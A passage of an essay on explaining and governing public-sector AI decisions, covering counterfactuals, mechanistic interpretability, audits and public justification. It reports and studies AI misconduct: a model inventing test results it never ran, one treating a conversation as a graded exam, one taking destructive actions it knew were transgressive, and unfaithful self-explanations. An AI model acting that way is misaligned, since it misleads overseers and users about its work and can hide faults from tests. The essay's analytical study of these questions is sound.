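SHAP can mislead in a similar way. It recovers each input's contribution exactly if the model is additive, meaning that each input contributes separately. The formula for z is additive, which is why the claimant's figures added up, but complex models usually aren't. Günther and colleagues describe a model that predicts heart disease. Among patients similar to one particular patient, the SHAP values for age rose with age, so a doctor might have expected the model to predict a higher risk if that patient were older. But when the researchers varied only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age increased.

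These are honest mistakes, but an organisation may also want to mislead. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that an adversary can manipulate SHAP values and can train a model whose counterfactuals are unstable. The council could use a simpler method, such as choosing the counterfactual about the late document because it makes the check look like the claimant's own fault. It could also change the group it compares her with when calculating the attribution. If it compared her only with young renters who had moved 2.5 times on average and sent nothing late, her moves would account for 0.4 of the difference in z and her late document for 0.5. The late document would then appear to be the main reason, although neither the formula nor her data had changed.

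Defenders of decision explanation can reply that rules could require the council's letter to list every input it used, state whom it compared the claimant with, and offer more than one counterfactual. Günther and colleagues propose an *explanation card*, on which the provider also states the conditions under which an explanation holds. On their sample card, the provider advises a loan applicant to build up savings, adds that this will work only if she doesn't open a checking account, and warns that changing jobs could alter the result. On its card, the council would have to warn the claimant about moving again. Such cards are an improvement because they make the organisation with access to the model responsible for finding the limits of its advice. The researchers have yet to test whether the cards prevent misunderstandings, though other experiments have examined whether explanations in general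 help people contest decisions.

A card can also show that no useful explanation is available. Vredenburgh accepts that some complex systems may allow only vague and somewhat inaccurate explanations, and would permit more of these when an institution hands out benefits people compete for, such as jobs. When the stakes are high and the decision imposes harm or concerns an entitlement, Vredenburgh would rule out a procedure that gives people no chance to understand how to comply with its rules. The council might then have to replace its network with something like the formula for z, even if that meant catching less fraud.

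Taylor is more pessimistic in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (2023), arguing that people's reasons for wanting explanations call for something difficult, if not impossible, to get from automated systems. Taylor recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Outcomes matter a good deal to our claimant, since comparing error rates could show that the council wrongly suspects people who move often, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a duplicated address change in her file. A simple letter listing the data and the rule could reveal it, and the council could write one without solving the harder problem of explaining a neural network.

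### The same standard for officials

Before the council bought its model, an officer might have picked out the same claim on a hunch, and nobody would have sent the claimant an explanation. Critics of a right to explanation that applies only to algorithms ask why a model should have to meet a standard that people don't.

Vredenburgh answers that people often do have to explain their decisions. Under British government guidance on workplace discipline, employers should set clear rules and record the reasons for any action, and American lenders must give consumers the "principal reasons" for refusing credit. The argument from self-advocacy also applies to an officer's hunch if it can delay someone's rent money. Wachter and colleagues want organisations to offer counterfactuals whether or not a decision was solely automated. A council that held people and models to the same standard would have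 to explain more of its officers' decisions, and would still have to explain the model's scores.

Vredenburgh goes further and argues that the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict, partly because XAI tools make explanations easy to produce. That is true of the formula for z but much less true of a complex network, for which Günther and colleagues show that an easily produced explanation may be worthless.

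A better reason to ask more of the model is that the 0.8 in its formula affects every claim in the city, while one officer's prejudice against people who move house affects only the claims that officer handles. An officer can also answer follow-up questions, though not always candidly. American discrimination law, as Vredenburgh notes, doesn't depend on employers' accounts of their own motives. It relies on statistical patterns in whom they hire and then requires them to justify the practice. A regulator could treat the council's model the same way.

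## The case for explaining the model's internal workings

Statistics about whom a model selects describe how it has treated people so far. They are a poor guide to how it will treat a claim unlike any it has scored before, and they can miss flaws that testing didn't reveal. People who put internal workings first argue that a developer's disclosures, a model's explanations of itself and a clean test record can all be wrong without anyone noticing, so someone has to be able to check the computation itself.

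### What tests can miss

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares training a generative model to growing a plant. Developers choose the conditions but don't design the structure that results, and they can't say precisely why the model picks one word over another. Amodei worries most that a model might learn to deceive people. Questioning the model couldn't rule this out, because a deceptive model could lie in its answers. Amodei wants the equivalent of a medical scan for models, which would probably reveal a tendency to lie, weaknesses in the safeguards and many other faults.

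In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), the philosophers Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires understanding how the parts of a trained network work together. Explainable AI (XAI) methods such as counterfactuals answer narrow questions, and even many of their answers combined don't provide that understanding. Testing can't replace it either, because a complex model has too many possible inputs to try them all.

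Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this flaw. When researchers studied the network, they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which explained the mistake and made others like it predictable. Kästner and Crook ask what would happen if an airport weapons scanner had the same flaw. An ordinary test can show that the label fools the model once someone thinks to try it, and knowing about the neurons helps people think of it.

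Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that no number of passed tests can prove a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective throughout its tests leaves the same record as one that never had it. Yet they argue that laws and official guidelines increasingly assume developers can supply evidence that hidden objectives are absent. They call a safety claim "fragile" if independent checkers can't reproduce the evidence or if the evidence doesn't support the claim, though a fragile claim may still be true.

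Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument in the same paper. They think behavioural tests are enough to measure bias, set bounds on robustness and show that a model has some capability. For the housing-benefit claimant, this means such tests can check whether the council's fraud model selects too many shift workers. The argument about concealment applies to large general-purpose models, which may be able to recognise a test, so it is more relevant to the council's chatbot than to its scoring model.

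### From activations to a graph

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. These are hard to interpret in language models because most neurons respond to many unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, which is known as superposition. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which are patterns across many neurons that often correspond to a recognisable concept.

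Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how Anthropic does this. They train a second network to reproduce the output of the original model's processing layers from a large stock of features. The training penalises both inaccuracy and the use of many features at once, so only a few features are active on any one word. In simplified form, the result for one layer is:

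> y = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ + e

Here y is the layer's output, aᵢ is how strongly feature i is active, and dᵢ is the fixed pattern of numbers that the feature contributes. The error term, e, is whatever the features fail to reproduce. (In the full method, features from earlier layers contribute to the sum as well.)

Suppose a layer in the council's network outputs (3.1, 1.9) for our claimant. A feature for varying income has the pattern (1, 0.5) and an activation of 2, so it contributes (2, 1). A feature for a recent move has the pattern (1, 1) and an activation of 1, so it contributes (1, 1). Together they make (3, 2), which leaves an error of (0.1, −0.1). The engineers can name the two features but don't know what the error means.

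Next, the researchers link the features into an *attribution graph*, a map of which features influenced which others on one particular input. The influence of a source feature s on a later feature t is:

> A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The weight w is the strength of the connection between them. A feature's total input is the sum of all the influences on it, and the feature becomes active if that total passes a threshold. Suppose the council's network has a later feature for "risky claim", with a threshold of 1. Income feeds into it with a weight of 0.6 and the move with a weight of 0.5, while the error adds 0.1. The total is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.8, so the feature is active.

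This graph is only a hypothesis, because the second network might reach the same output by a different route from the original. The engineers can test it by turning features off in the original network. With the income feature off, the total should fall to 0.6 and the "risky claim" feature should become inactive. With only the move feature off, the total should fall to 1.3 and the "risky claim" feature should stay active. If the claimant's score doesn't change as predicted, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

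*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) reports tests like these on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin, and the graph showed an intermediate step through "Texas". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features in their place, the answer changed to Sacramento. This intervention makes the explanation mechanistic as defined in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), which requires such explanations to be causal and falsifiable.

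### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the sum 36 + 59 and traced how it arrived at 95. They found two parallel routes. On the rough route, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact route, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

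The exact route appeared in unexpected places. The model used the same "6 plus 9" feature to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of a journal, apparently by counting forward from the journal's founding around 1960. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the feature supplies the last digit.

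The researchers then asked the model how it had worked out 36 + 59. It described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and add the tens. But when the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same rough and exact routes as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. In their view, training on sums produced whatever computation gave the right digits, while training on human writing taught the model to explain addition as people do.

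Explanations given to the public could therefore be plausible but wrong. If the council replaced its scoring model with a large language model that read each claim, decided whether to check it and wrote the letter, the letter to our claimant might cite her varying income when the decision actually depended on her postcode. Because that reason would fit her file, she would spend her appeal arguing about payslips. An official reading the letter couldn't detect the problem either. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* the Court of Justice required an account of the procedure "actually applied", and a model's explanation of its own decision isn't good evidence of that.

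The example doesn't discredit every explanation. A model's stated reasons can help people judge an answer even if they played no part in producing it. Carrying the 1, for instance, is a good way to check that 95 is right. The council can also check a counterfactual without looking inside the network, by changing the claimant's income in the data and running the model again. The example proves that a fluent self-explanation can be false, but it covers only one sum on one fairly small model, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

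### How much the methods explain

No single figure captures how much of a model's computation researchers can now explain. The best-known measurements date from 2025 and concern different models.

| What the researchers looked at | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How often the feature-based copy of a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word or word fragment as the original | 50% of the test prompts | Ameisen and colleagues |
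| How often an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave them a satisfying insight | About a quarter of the prompts they tried | Lindsey and colleagues |
| How many features they had found in Claude 3 Sonnet | Over 30 million, when even a small model may have a billion or more | Amodei |

Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts on which the original model was very confident, so the 50% comes from harder cases than usual. They can make the copy match the original exactly on any one prompt, but only by adding back the error term, which they can't interpret. The graphs also omit some of the computation. A mechanism called attention moves information from one word to another in a language model, and the graphs show what information moved but not why it moved there.

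Reading the results takes a lot of work. Ameisen and colleagues prune each graph to about a tenth of its nodes, losing 20% of the behaviour it explained, and may still have to examine hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. Training the feature network also takes a lot of computing power, though researchers can then reuse it for many prompts.

Papers from 2026 suggest that scale is still the main obstacle. Seth and Sankarapu think independent checkers could already run some tests on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) inside secure hardware that keeps the model secret. For models of 405 billion parameters and more, they call the full set of tests "aspirational". *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) warns that exhaustive checks on the largest models require too much computation to be practical, and that the field lacks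 the standard auditing procedures it would need for governance. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but the evidence published so far shows a much more partial ability.

### Looking inside before release

Partial methods are nevertheless now used in real audits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes how Anthropic examined the model's internal states before its release in September. Anthropic used a *natural language autoencoder*, a tool that describes the model's activations at one point in a text in ordinary words. An AI investigator used the tool to search transcripts for places where these descriptions differed from what the model had written, and people reviewed the patterns it found.

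In one transcript, the model had rewritten the computer opponent for a browser game. It reported that in its test runs the second version "wins decisively", although it could not run code in that conversation. The tool's descriptions of the model's activations at that point included "never actually ran it in the session". In another transcript, the model talked for many simulated months with a user who had become dependent on it, and handled this well. The descriptions repeatedly referred to a graded exercise, though nobody had mentioned grading.

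A reader who knew that the model couldn't run code would have caught the invented test without special tools. The activations add a reason to treat it as fabrication rather than confusion, which may need a different fix. The second case bears more directly on the argument about tests, because a model's good conduct in a conversation is weaker evidence of how it will treat a real person if its internal state represents that conversation as an exam.

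Anthropic didn't consider any of these patterns a sign of serious misalignment. Most of the transcripts came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic's behavioural monitoring had already flagged them, so the audit wasn't an independent search for unknown faults. Anthropic also reports that it read the internal states but did not alter them to see whether the behaviour changed. And because the tool generates fluent text, its descriptions could in principle be as unfaithful as the story about carrying the 1. The descriptions are useful leads but not tested mechanistic explanations.

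Other audits in 2026 also used internal evidence. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods Anthropic applied to Claude Mythos Preview in April, lists "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" among the feature labels. In June Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was "aware that these actions are transgressive".

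### Evidence an outsider could reproduce

Seth and Sankarapu want to turn this sort of work into evidence that an outsider can check, beginning with voluntary pilots. The developer would first make a specific claim, for instance that its model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. It would then supply three kinds of evidence:

- a *linear probe*, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts whether a prompt calls for a refusal;
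- an experiment that identifies the components responsible, by showing that refusals drop when researchers disable them;
- a comparison showing that this internal structure appeared during safety training and not earlier.

An independent body would set minimum standards in advance. For instance, the probe would have to rank an example with the relevant property above one without it at least 95% of the time. The checker would then repeat the work within a fixed amount of computing time, perhaps one day on a single high-end chip, and publish the result even if the attempt failed.

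The standard for the probe comes from a deception experiment that Seth and Sankarapu cite, in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Those rates are impressive, but such a probe is less useful when deception is rare. If 100 responses in a million are deceptive, the probe will catch nearly all of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms. An investigator could use the flags to choose which responses to examine, but would be unwise to treat a flag as proof of deception.

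Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025) suggest in *Interpretability as Alignment* that insurers, certification bodies and organisations that buy AI systems could also use this evidence. They also warn of "explanation theater", compelling explanations of a network that don't hold up under scrutiny. An auditor who accepts such an explanation may become more confident in a dangerous model than an auditor who never looked inside.

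Seth and Sankarapu concede that a probe or an experiment can be reproducible and still identify the wrong mechanism, and that a developer could train a model to look good on the tests. They ask for three kinds of evidence because it is harder to fake all three, or to be mistaken about all three in the same way. If the pilots fail, Seth and Sankarapu would rather have governments demand narrower safety claims than accept weaker evidence.

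### Is the aim realistic?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay in AI Frontiers, argues that mechanistic interpretability research is pursuing the wrong goal. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and psychologists don't explain a decision neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to understand has to omit almost all of that information, including rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones.

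Critics also think interpretability research has a poor record. Saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image mattered to a model, barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different dataset. A months-long Google DeepMind study of a 70-billion-parameter model found components that seemed to perform a task, but they performed worse when the task's format changed slightly. DeepMind later gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading method for finding features inside a model, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

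One reply is that the field has learned from these failures. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list omits the attribution graphs that Anthropic had published two months earlier. Researchers test those graphs by intervening in the original model, which would reveal a graph that looks plausible but doesn't reflect how the model works. But Anthropic's researchers reported useful insight on only a quarter of prompts, so the graphs hardly refute the criticism.

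Defenders can also point to a blind exercise in which one group gave a model a hidden objective and several teams tried to discover it. Seth and Sankarapu report that teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. This shows the value of giving investigators access, but it doesn't separate the benefit of the tools from that of the data.

A more modest reply is that an auditor doesn't need to understand the whole model. To investigate whether it refuses dangerous requests, she needs evidence only about refusal. I don't think this answers Kästner and Crook, who called for an understanding of the whole system because people can't foresee every danger. A narrow check, like an ordinary test, helps only with the faults that someone has thought to look for.

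The problem is worse for claims that a model lacks a mechanism. Finding features for deception is evidence of such a mechanism, but finding none doesn't rule it out, because it may be in the error term or among features researchers haven't yet identified. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists as an open question whether anyone can verify that a specific harmful mechanism is absent.

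Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they recommend starting from patterns of activity across many neurons. They say they have used this approach, called representation engineering, to make models more honest and harder to attack. They have a stake in this method, just as Amodei has in Anthropic's. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a linear probe reads patterns across many neurons without tracing a circuit. Their criticism is a strong argument against expecting a complete explanation, but a much weaker one against using internal evidence to investigate a particular fault.

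### Experts and everyone else

Few people propose sending the housing-benefit claimant a graph of the council's neural network. Amodei comes closest to linking internal workings with individual decisions when he says that the law requires explanations for mortgage assessments, so opacity can legally prevent lenders from using AI to make them. Even then, an applicant would want reasons that someone had checked against the network rather than a graph of it.

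Publishing mechanistic findings for other researchers to check is easier to defend. But Seth and Sankarapu point out that a map of the components behind a model's refusals could help someone disable them.

The more common claim is that the public benefits when experts have mechanistic explanations, much as a patient benefits from a scan that only a radiologist can read. For this to work, the experts must find real faults, be free to report them (which depends partly on who gets access), and reach someone with the power to act. A radiologist also works on the patient's behalf, whereas the people who examined Claude's activations work for the company that sells it. In Bovens's terms, a company that publishes a study of its own model has informed a forum, but the forum must also be able to question the company.

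*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a 2026 conference paper, describes how experts might divide the work. Experts in the field where a system operates would define what counts as safe. Technical auditors would find and test the relevant parts of the network, then translate their findings into ordinary terms and estimate how much of the behaviour those findings explain. After a repair, they would check that it lasts and has no side effects. The paper concludes that current methods can't yet find the relevant parts automatically at scale, or translate the findings faithfully and measure how much of the behaviour they explain.

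In the council's case, a benefits lawyer might specify that a claimant's score must not depend on disability. Engineers could look for units that respond to a proxy, such as gaps in employment, and report how much of the score those units account for. The claimant's adviser could then quote the report. For a model this small, comparing outcomes would probably reveal the problem with less work, and the engineers would then use evidence from inside the model to fix it.

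The translation is a weak point, especially if language models write the audit reports. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026) describes a test in which researchers supply internal evidence from a different case and measure whether the report still relies on it. A councillor reading such a report could not tell that the technical evidence was about another model's behaviour.

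Amodei doesn't think governments should require scans yet, because it isn't clear what a law should require companies to do. He instead proposes that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release.

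## The case for public justification, audit and appeal

The council could publish its notice, its letters and a map of its network without having to change anything. People who put public justification first want the officials who run a system to defend it openly, independent auditors to check what those officials tell the public, and the claimant to be able to appeal.

### Seeing a system and governing it

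This view owes much to *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018), which rejects the assumption that anyone who can see a system knows how it works and can govern it. The paper lists ten limitations of transparency, several of which *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises. Descriptions go out of date as systems change. Visibility can weaken the people it exposes and strengthen actors who don't deserve trust. It can also create false confidence in systems too complex for anyone to understand.

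Even an accurate, current description needs a reader who understands it and wants to use it. In *Transparent to whom?*, Kemper and Kolkman (2019) conclude that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience.

Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort temporary visa applications by risk. The department has published an impact assessment, a questionnaire whose weighted answers give each system an impact level from I to IV, and a peer review by the National Research Council. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The documents stress transparency and safeguards, but applicants were comparing cases to guess how the department decides. They also described the effects of long waits, which Das and colleagues think the assessment doesn't adequately capture. Reddit users may not be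 typical applicants, and the comparison can't show how much applicants would have learned from reading the assessment. It does show that publishing the documents hadn't met these applicants' need to know how officials judged their cases.

### How a helpful letter gives the council power

Pamuk develops the argument furthest, distinguishing *power to*, the ability to achieve what you want, from *power over*, the ability to change what someone else does. A correct counterfactual explanation gives the claimant more power to get her rent paid on time, but Pamuk argues that it also gives the council more power over her.

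In its letter, the council told her to send her documents on time, but not why late documents matter or how reliable the model is. She can follow or ignore this advice, but she can't examine it. The advice was also chosen from several true alternatives. If the council chose what it thought best for her, Pamuk sees a danger of paternalism. If software chose the smallest change, or chose at random, perhaps nobody considered her interests. She can't tell which happened, and because she needs the money, she has little choice but to comply.

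Pamuk imagines a much worse case, in which a child-protection algorithm tells parents how to get back a child the state has taken. They might have to stop drinking, accept mental health treatment or move house. The parents couldn't question how any of these changes was connected to their child's return.

A social worker can make the same demands, but parents can argue with her and are more likely to understand her reasons. Pamuk adds that people who follow an algorithm's advice make its predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform. This last point is doubtful, because a dishonest claimant who learns to send her papers on time lowers her score without becoming more honest, so the model gets worse at finding fraud.

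The council already had the power to delay the claimant's rent before it wrote to her, and withholding the advice would not have made her freer. Pamuk accepts that correct counterfactuals help people get what they want. The stronger part of the criticism is that counterfactuals are a poor basis for accountability, because they explain the decision by something about the claimant. A letter about her late document draws her attention to her own conduct and away from the council's decision to look for fraud in this way.

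### How technical detail gives experts power

Pamuk uses "transparency" to mean disclosing technical information about a model, such as its structure and the influence of each input, rather than just announcing that the council uses one. This information includes calculations that most people can't follow and leaves out the background they would need to interpret them.

Experts therefore have to select, simplify and translate the information. Officials often don't understand the systems they use, so they hire outside experts, frequently from the company that built the system. These experts gain influence over officials and the public, but the usual arrangements for holding officials accountable don't cover the experts. They also make moral judgements, because testing a model for bias requires deciding what counts as bias.

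The methods also leave room for manipulation, because many XAI tools explain a simplified model, and whoever builds it can clarify some parts of the original and obscure others.

Pamuk doubts that disclosure of this kind should make people trust the government, because officials who publish information they know the public can't evaluate haven't shown they are willing to share power. Still, Pamuk prefers transparency to total opacity and wants other institutions to keep the experts in check.

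### Reasons that citizens can judge

Pamuk's alternative, the system-level justification, has to be intelligible, normative and systemic.

A public justification must be *intelligible* because people can't reject a system that works against their interests unless they understand what it does. A clear technical explanation may not be enough. A parent can be told that her postcode and shopping habits raised her child's risk score and still not understand why they should matter. Experts may not know either, and some legal scholars conclude that governments needn't offer an intuitive link between inputs and decisions. Pamuk would instead have officials explain the parts of the system that people chose. The council can explain why it wants to find fraud and how many honest people it is prepared to check, even if it can't explain why moving house predicts fraud.

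The justification must be *normative*, meaning that it defends the system by appealing to a value or standard. Binns wants officials to appeal to values that nobody could reasonably reject. Pamuk, who thinks this makes citizens passive recipients of reasons, would let officials appeal to contested, even partisan, values. Citizens would then judge those reasons through legislative scrutiny, public hearings, the press and protest.

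It must also be *systemic*, covering the data, the model, the staff who use it and the effects on different groups. Pamuk argues that showing the system is lawful isn't enough, because a machine-learning system creates new winners and losers much as a change to welfare benefits does. The council's lawyers could show that checking more shift workers is legal, but voters would still have to decide whether it is fair.

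### Three cases

In March 2025 US Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups and revoking their visas. News outlets reported 1,400 revocations in the first month and a half. The government first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It didn't show students the evidence against them or explain how it used the AI tool.

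Pamuk considers what different explanations would have achieved. A student given a counterfactual explanation might learn that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted certain phrases, which would teach other students to censor themselves. A technical disclosure might list the phrases that counted most, perhaps including verses from the Quran, but it would not show whether the system was biased. To give a system-level justification, officials would have to explain how they defined "pro-Hamas", whose posts they used to train the model, and how many mistaken revocations they would accept to catch one real sympathiser.

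The government gave none of these explanations, so the case illustrates Pamuk's argument but doesn't test it. It also raises a difficulty for an account centred on citizens, because foreign students can't vote and a government might defend the policy openly and win approval for it. Pamuk sees political accountability as a supplement to the courts, and these students would probably need the courts.

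Pamuk's second case did lead to consequences. After cancelling A-level exams during the pandemic, the British government used an algorithm to assign the grades students needed for university. The algorithm relied on each school's past results and each student's rank within the school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools suffered the biggest reductions. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Protests followed, and the head of the exam regulator and the most senior civil servant at the education department left their posts.

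The algorithm wasn't a machine-learning system and, according to Pamuk, it broke no law. From counterfactuals, good students at state schools would have learned only that they had to work even harder. Pamuk says that because the government explained its aims, people could trace the pattern of grades to particular choices and hold those responsible to account. But students could also compare their grades with their teachers' predictions, and they could organise because they learned of the damage at the same time. Housing-benefit claimants are scattered across a city and get their letters one by one, so a public justification alone is less likely to start a protest among them.

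In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Family Screening Tool assigns a risk score to each child referred to the child welfare service. Call screeners use the score and their own judgement to decide whether to send an investigator. The county was unusually open about the tool. It published much of its data and method, commissioned outside evaluations and an ethics study, and let a researcher observe the screening centre.

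Experts then disagreed about whether the tool was biased. Its designers reported that it had reduced racial bias, and a commissioned evaluation found no significant racial bias. Other researchers found racial disparities in its predictions, which screeners had reduced because they distrusted the tool. Another critic argued that the tool discriminated against poor families. Pamuk objects that this remained an argument among experts. County officials never defended their aims and trade-offs in a public forum that could reach the families most affected.

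A public hearing might have settled what the county should count as fair, but researchers needed the county's data to determine whether the predictions were biased. Without the county's openness, there would have been much less evidence to argue about. The case therefore supports Pamuk's claim that technical transparency isn't enough, but it also shows how much serious public debate depends on that transparency.

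### What the public says it wants

British surveys have found strong support for regulation and appeal. *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports a nationally representative survey of 3,513 UK residents in late 2024. A year later, the Ada Lovelace Institute polled another 1,928 adults about regulation. Imogen Parker, one of its associate directors, gives the results in an opinion piece, *Great (public) expectations* (2025).

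| What people supported | Share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% | Late 2024 |
| Procedures for appealing against AI decisions would make them more comfortable | 65% | Late 2024 |
| Information on how AI made a decision about them would make them more comfortable | 61% | Late 2024 |
| It is important that government or regulators can stop the use of a seriously harmful product | 88% | Late 2024 |
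| It is important that AI is regulated independently | 89% | Late 2025 |
| Safety testing should be mandatory | 82% | Late 2025 |

Support for laws had risen from 62% in the survey's first wave, reported in the Alan Turing Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2023). In that wave, 59% wanted clear procedures for appealing to a human.

These figures don't show that people would choose appeal over explanation. Respondents could select as many sources of comfort as they liked, the gap between appeal and information is only four points, and in the same survey far more people put explanations ahead of accuracy than the reverse. People may also feel comfortable with AI for reasons other than how well they are protected. The later poll measured how important people said independent regulation was, not what they would give up for it, although 89% agreed that AI products should wait until companies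 prove them safe "even if this slows things down".

CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* describes the 89% as support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Parker describes it only as agreement that independent regulation is important, and reports support for particular powers separately. Large majorities also backed those powers, including 89% who supported halting the use of tools found to cause harm.

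In *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment using short scenarios about AI in the public sector, varying who gave an account and who received it. Participants saw humans as more legitimate account givers than AI systems, and officials who operate a system as more legitimate than its developers. They also preferred that the account be given to citizens rather than to political leaders or experts.

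This fits Pamuk's view that officials should justify a system to the public, but the study measures perceived legitimacy and doesn't show that citizens would be good at spotting a false account. The preference for citizens over experts also offers little support for relying mainly on professional auditors.

### Who checks the reasons

The council publicly promised to finish every check within two weeks and said that its scheme catches more fraud. If nobody can see the records, the council could break that promise and still sound responsible. Officials can also give an attractive reason for a choice they made on other grounds, such as saving staff time.

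An independent auditor could measure how long the checks take, compare error rates for shift workers and others, and find out whether the model catches more fraud than random selection would. This again relies on experts, whose power worries Pamuk. The danger is smaller if the auditor has no commercial tie to the supplier, publishes the method as well as the result, and has to answer questions from councillors and claimants' groups. The council still has to justify any extra checking of shift workers that the audit measures.

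Governments may not know whether their checks on AI work. In May 2026, Horton reported the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that the British government lacks ways to measure whether its oversight of AI is effective (*Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*). A council could have an ethics board, an auditor and an appeals form without knowing whether any of them prevents mistakes.

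The safeguard governments rely on most is having a person review the algorithm's output before anyone acts on it. In its notice, the council assured claimants that an officer, not the model, makes every decision. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend such oversight. Of these, 23 were passed or proposed laws, eight were guidance, and ten concerned American criminal-justice risk assessments or the Allegheny tool.

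Green finds that most research contradicts these policies' assumption that people can reliably do the job they are given. For example, people are known to rely too heavily on the algorithm's advice. Green argues that the policies also do harm, by making flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and by letting agencies and suppliers shift the blame to junior staff. If the council wrongly stopped a claimant's rent, it could blame the officer who had accepted the score.

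The Allegheny screeners are a partial exception, since one group of researchers credits them with reducing the tool's racial disparities. But the screeners did so because they distrusted the tool, and a county can hardly rely on that distrust when it has told staff to use the tool.

Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with *institutional oversight*. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and give evidence that it improves human decisions. If the agency plans to have staff review the output, it would also have to show that this kind of review works. It would then publish its case, which would have to pass public review before the agency could use the algorithm.

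In Pamuk's form of accountability, officials defend their actions afterwards, though Pamuk would also welcome public involvement in design. Green's form requires evidence as well as reasons before a system is approved, so it protects better against empty justifications. Under Green's form, the council would have to test whether officers who see the scores make better decisions than officers who don't. But nobody can know at the time of approval how a system will behave after several years of use, so the council would still need later audits.

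### Audit and appeal without disclosure or explanation

An audit doesn't require the public to know anything about a model. An auditor with legal access to the council's records could compare outcomes for different groups even if the council had never published a notice, and without an explanation of how the model works. But if the auditor reported only to the council, the council could ignore the result. Disclosure lets other people ask for an audit and find out whether the council followed its recommendations.

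Appeals depend much more directly on notice, because claimants can't challenge the data in a model they have never heard of. In the 2024 survey, only 18% of people had heard of AI being used to assess eligibility for welfare benefits.

Whether the claimant also needs an explanation depends on what the appeal is for. Suppose a second officer looks at her payslips and tenancy papers without seeing the score, decides that her claim is honest and releases the money. The appeal has worked without anyone explaining the model. This differs from the review that Green criticises, because the officer isn't judging an algorithm's recommendation and the claimant can supply facts that the model never had. An officer who does see the score may show the same tendency to defer to it.

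But the fresh look won't correct the council's records. If the council has counted one of her moves twice, the model will probably select her again next year, unless a decision explanation lets her find the mistake. To argue that the council shouldn't use address changes at all, she needs its reasons for using them. The students who lost their visas under "Catch and Revoke" were worse off, because they had neither evidence nor grounds to respond to.

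People seem to want these protections together. The experiment in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?* (2025) found that notice, explanations, the option of a hearing and human involvement made government use of algorithms more acceptable. Greater acceptance doesn't prove the combination works, and Green's findings suggest that human involvement may reassure people more than it protects them.

Appeals could also help auditors if the council recorded why they succeeded. One claimant's duplicated address looks like a clerical slip, but an auditor who saw forty such cases would know to check how the council matches its records.

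## What people ask to know about an AI system

Each of the four positions rests partly on a guess about what people like the housing-benefit claimant want to know. If she could ask the council one question, she might ask what the model is for, why it selected her, how it works internally or who decided to use it. Researchers have asked members of the public to make similar choices, and the answers depend a good deal on the wording.

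### A notice designed by members of the public

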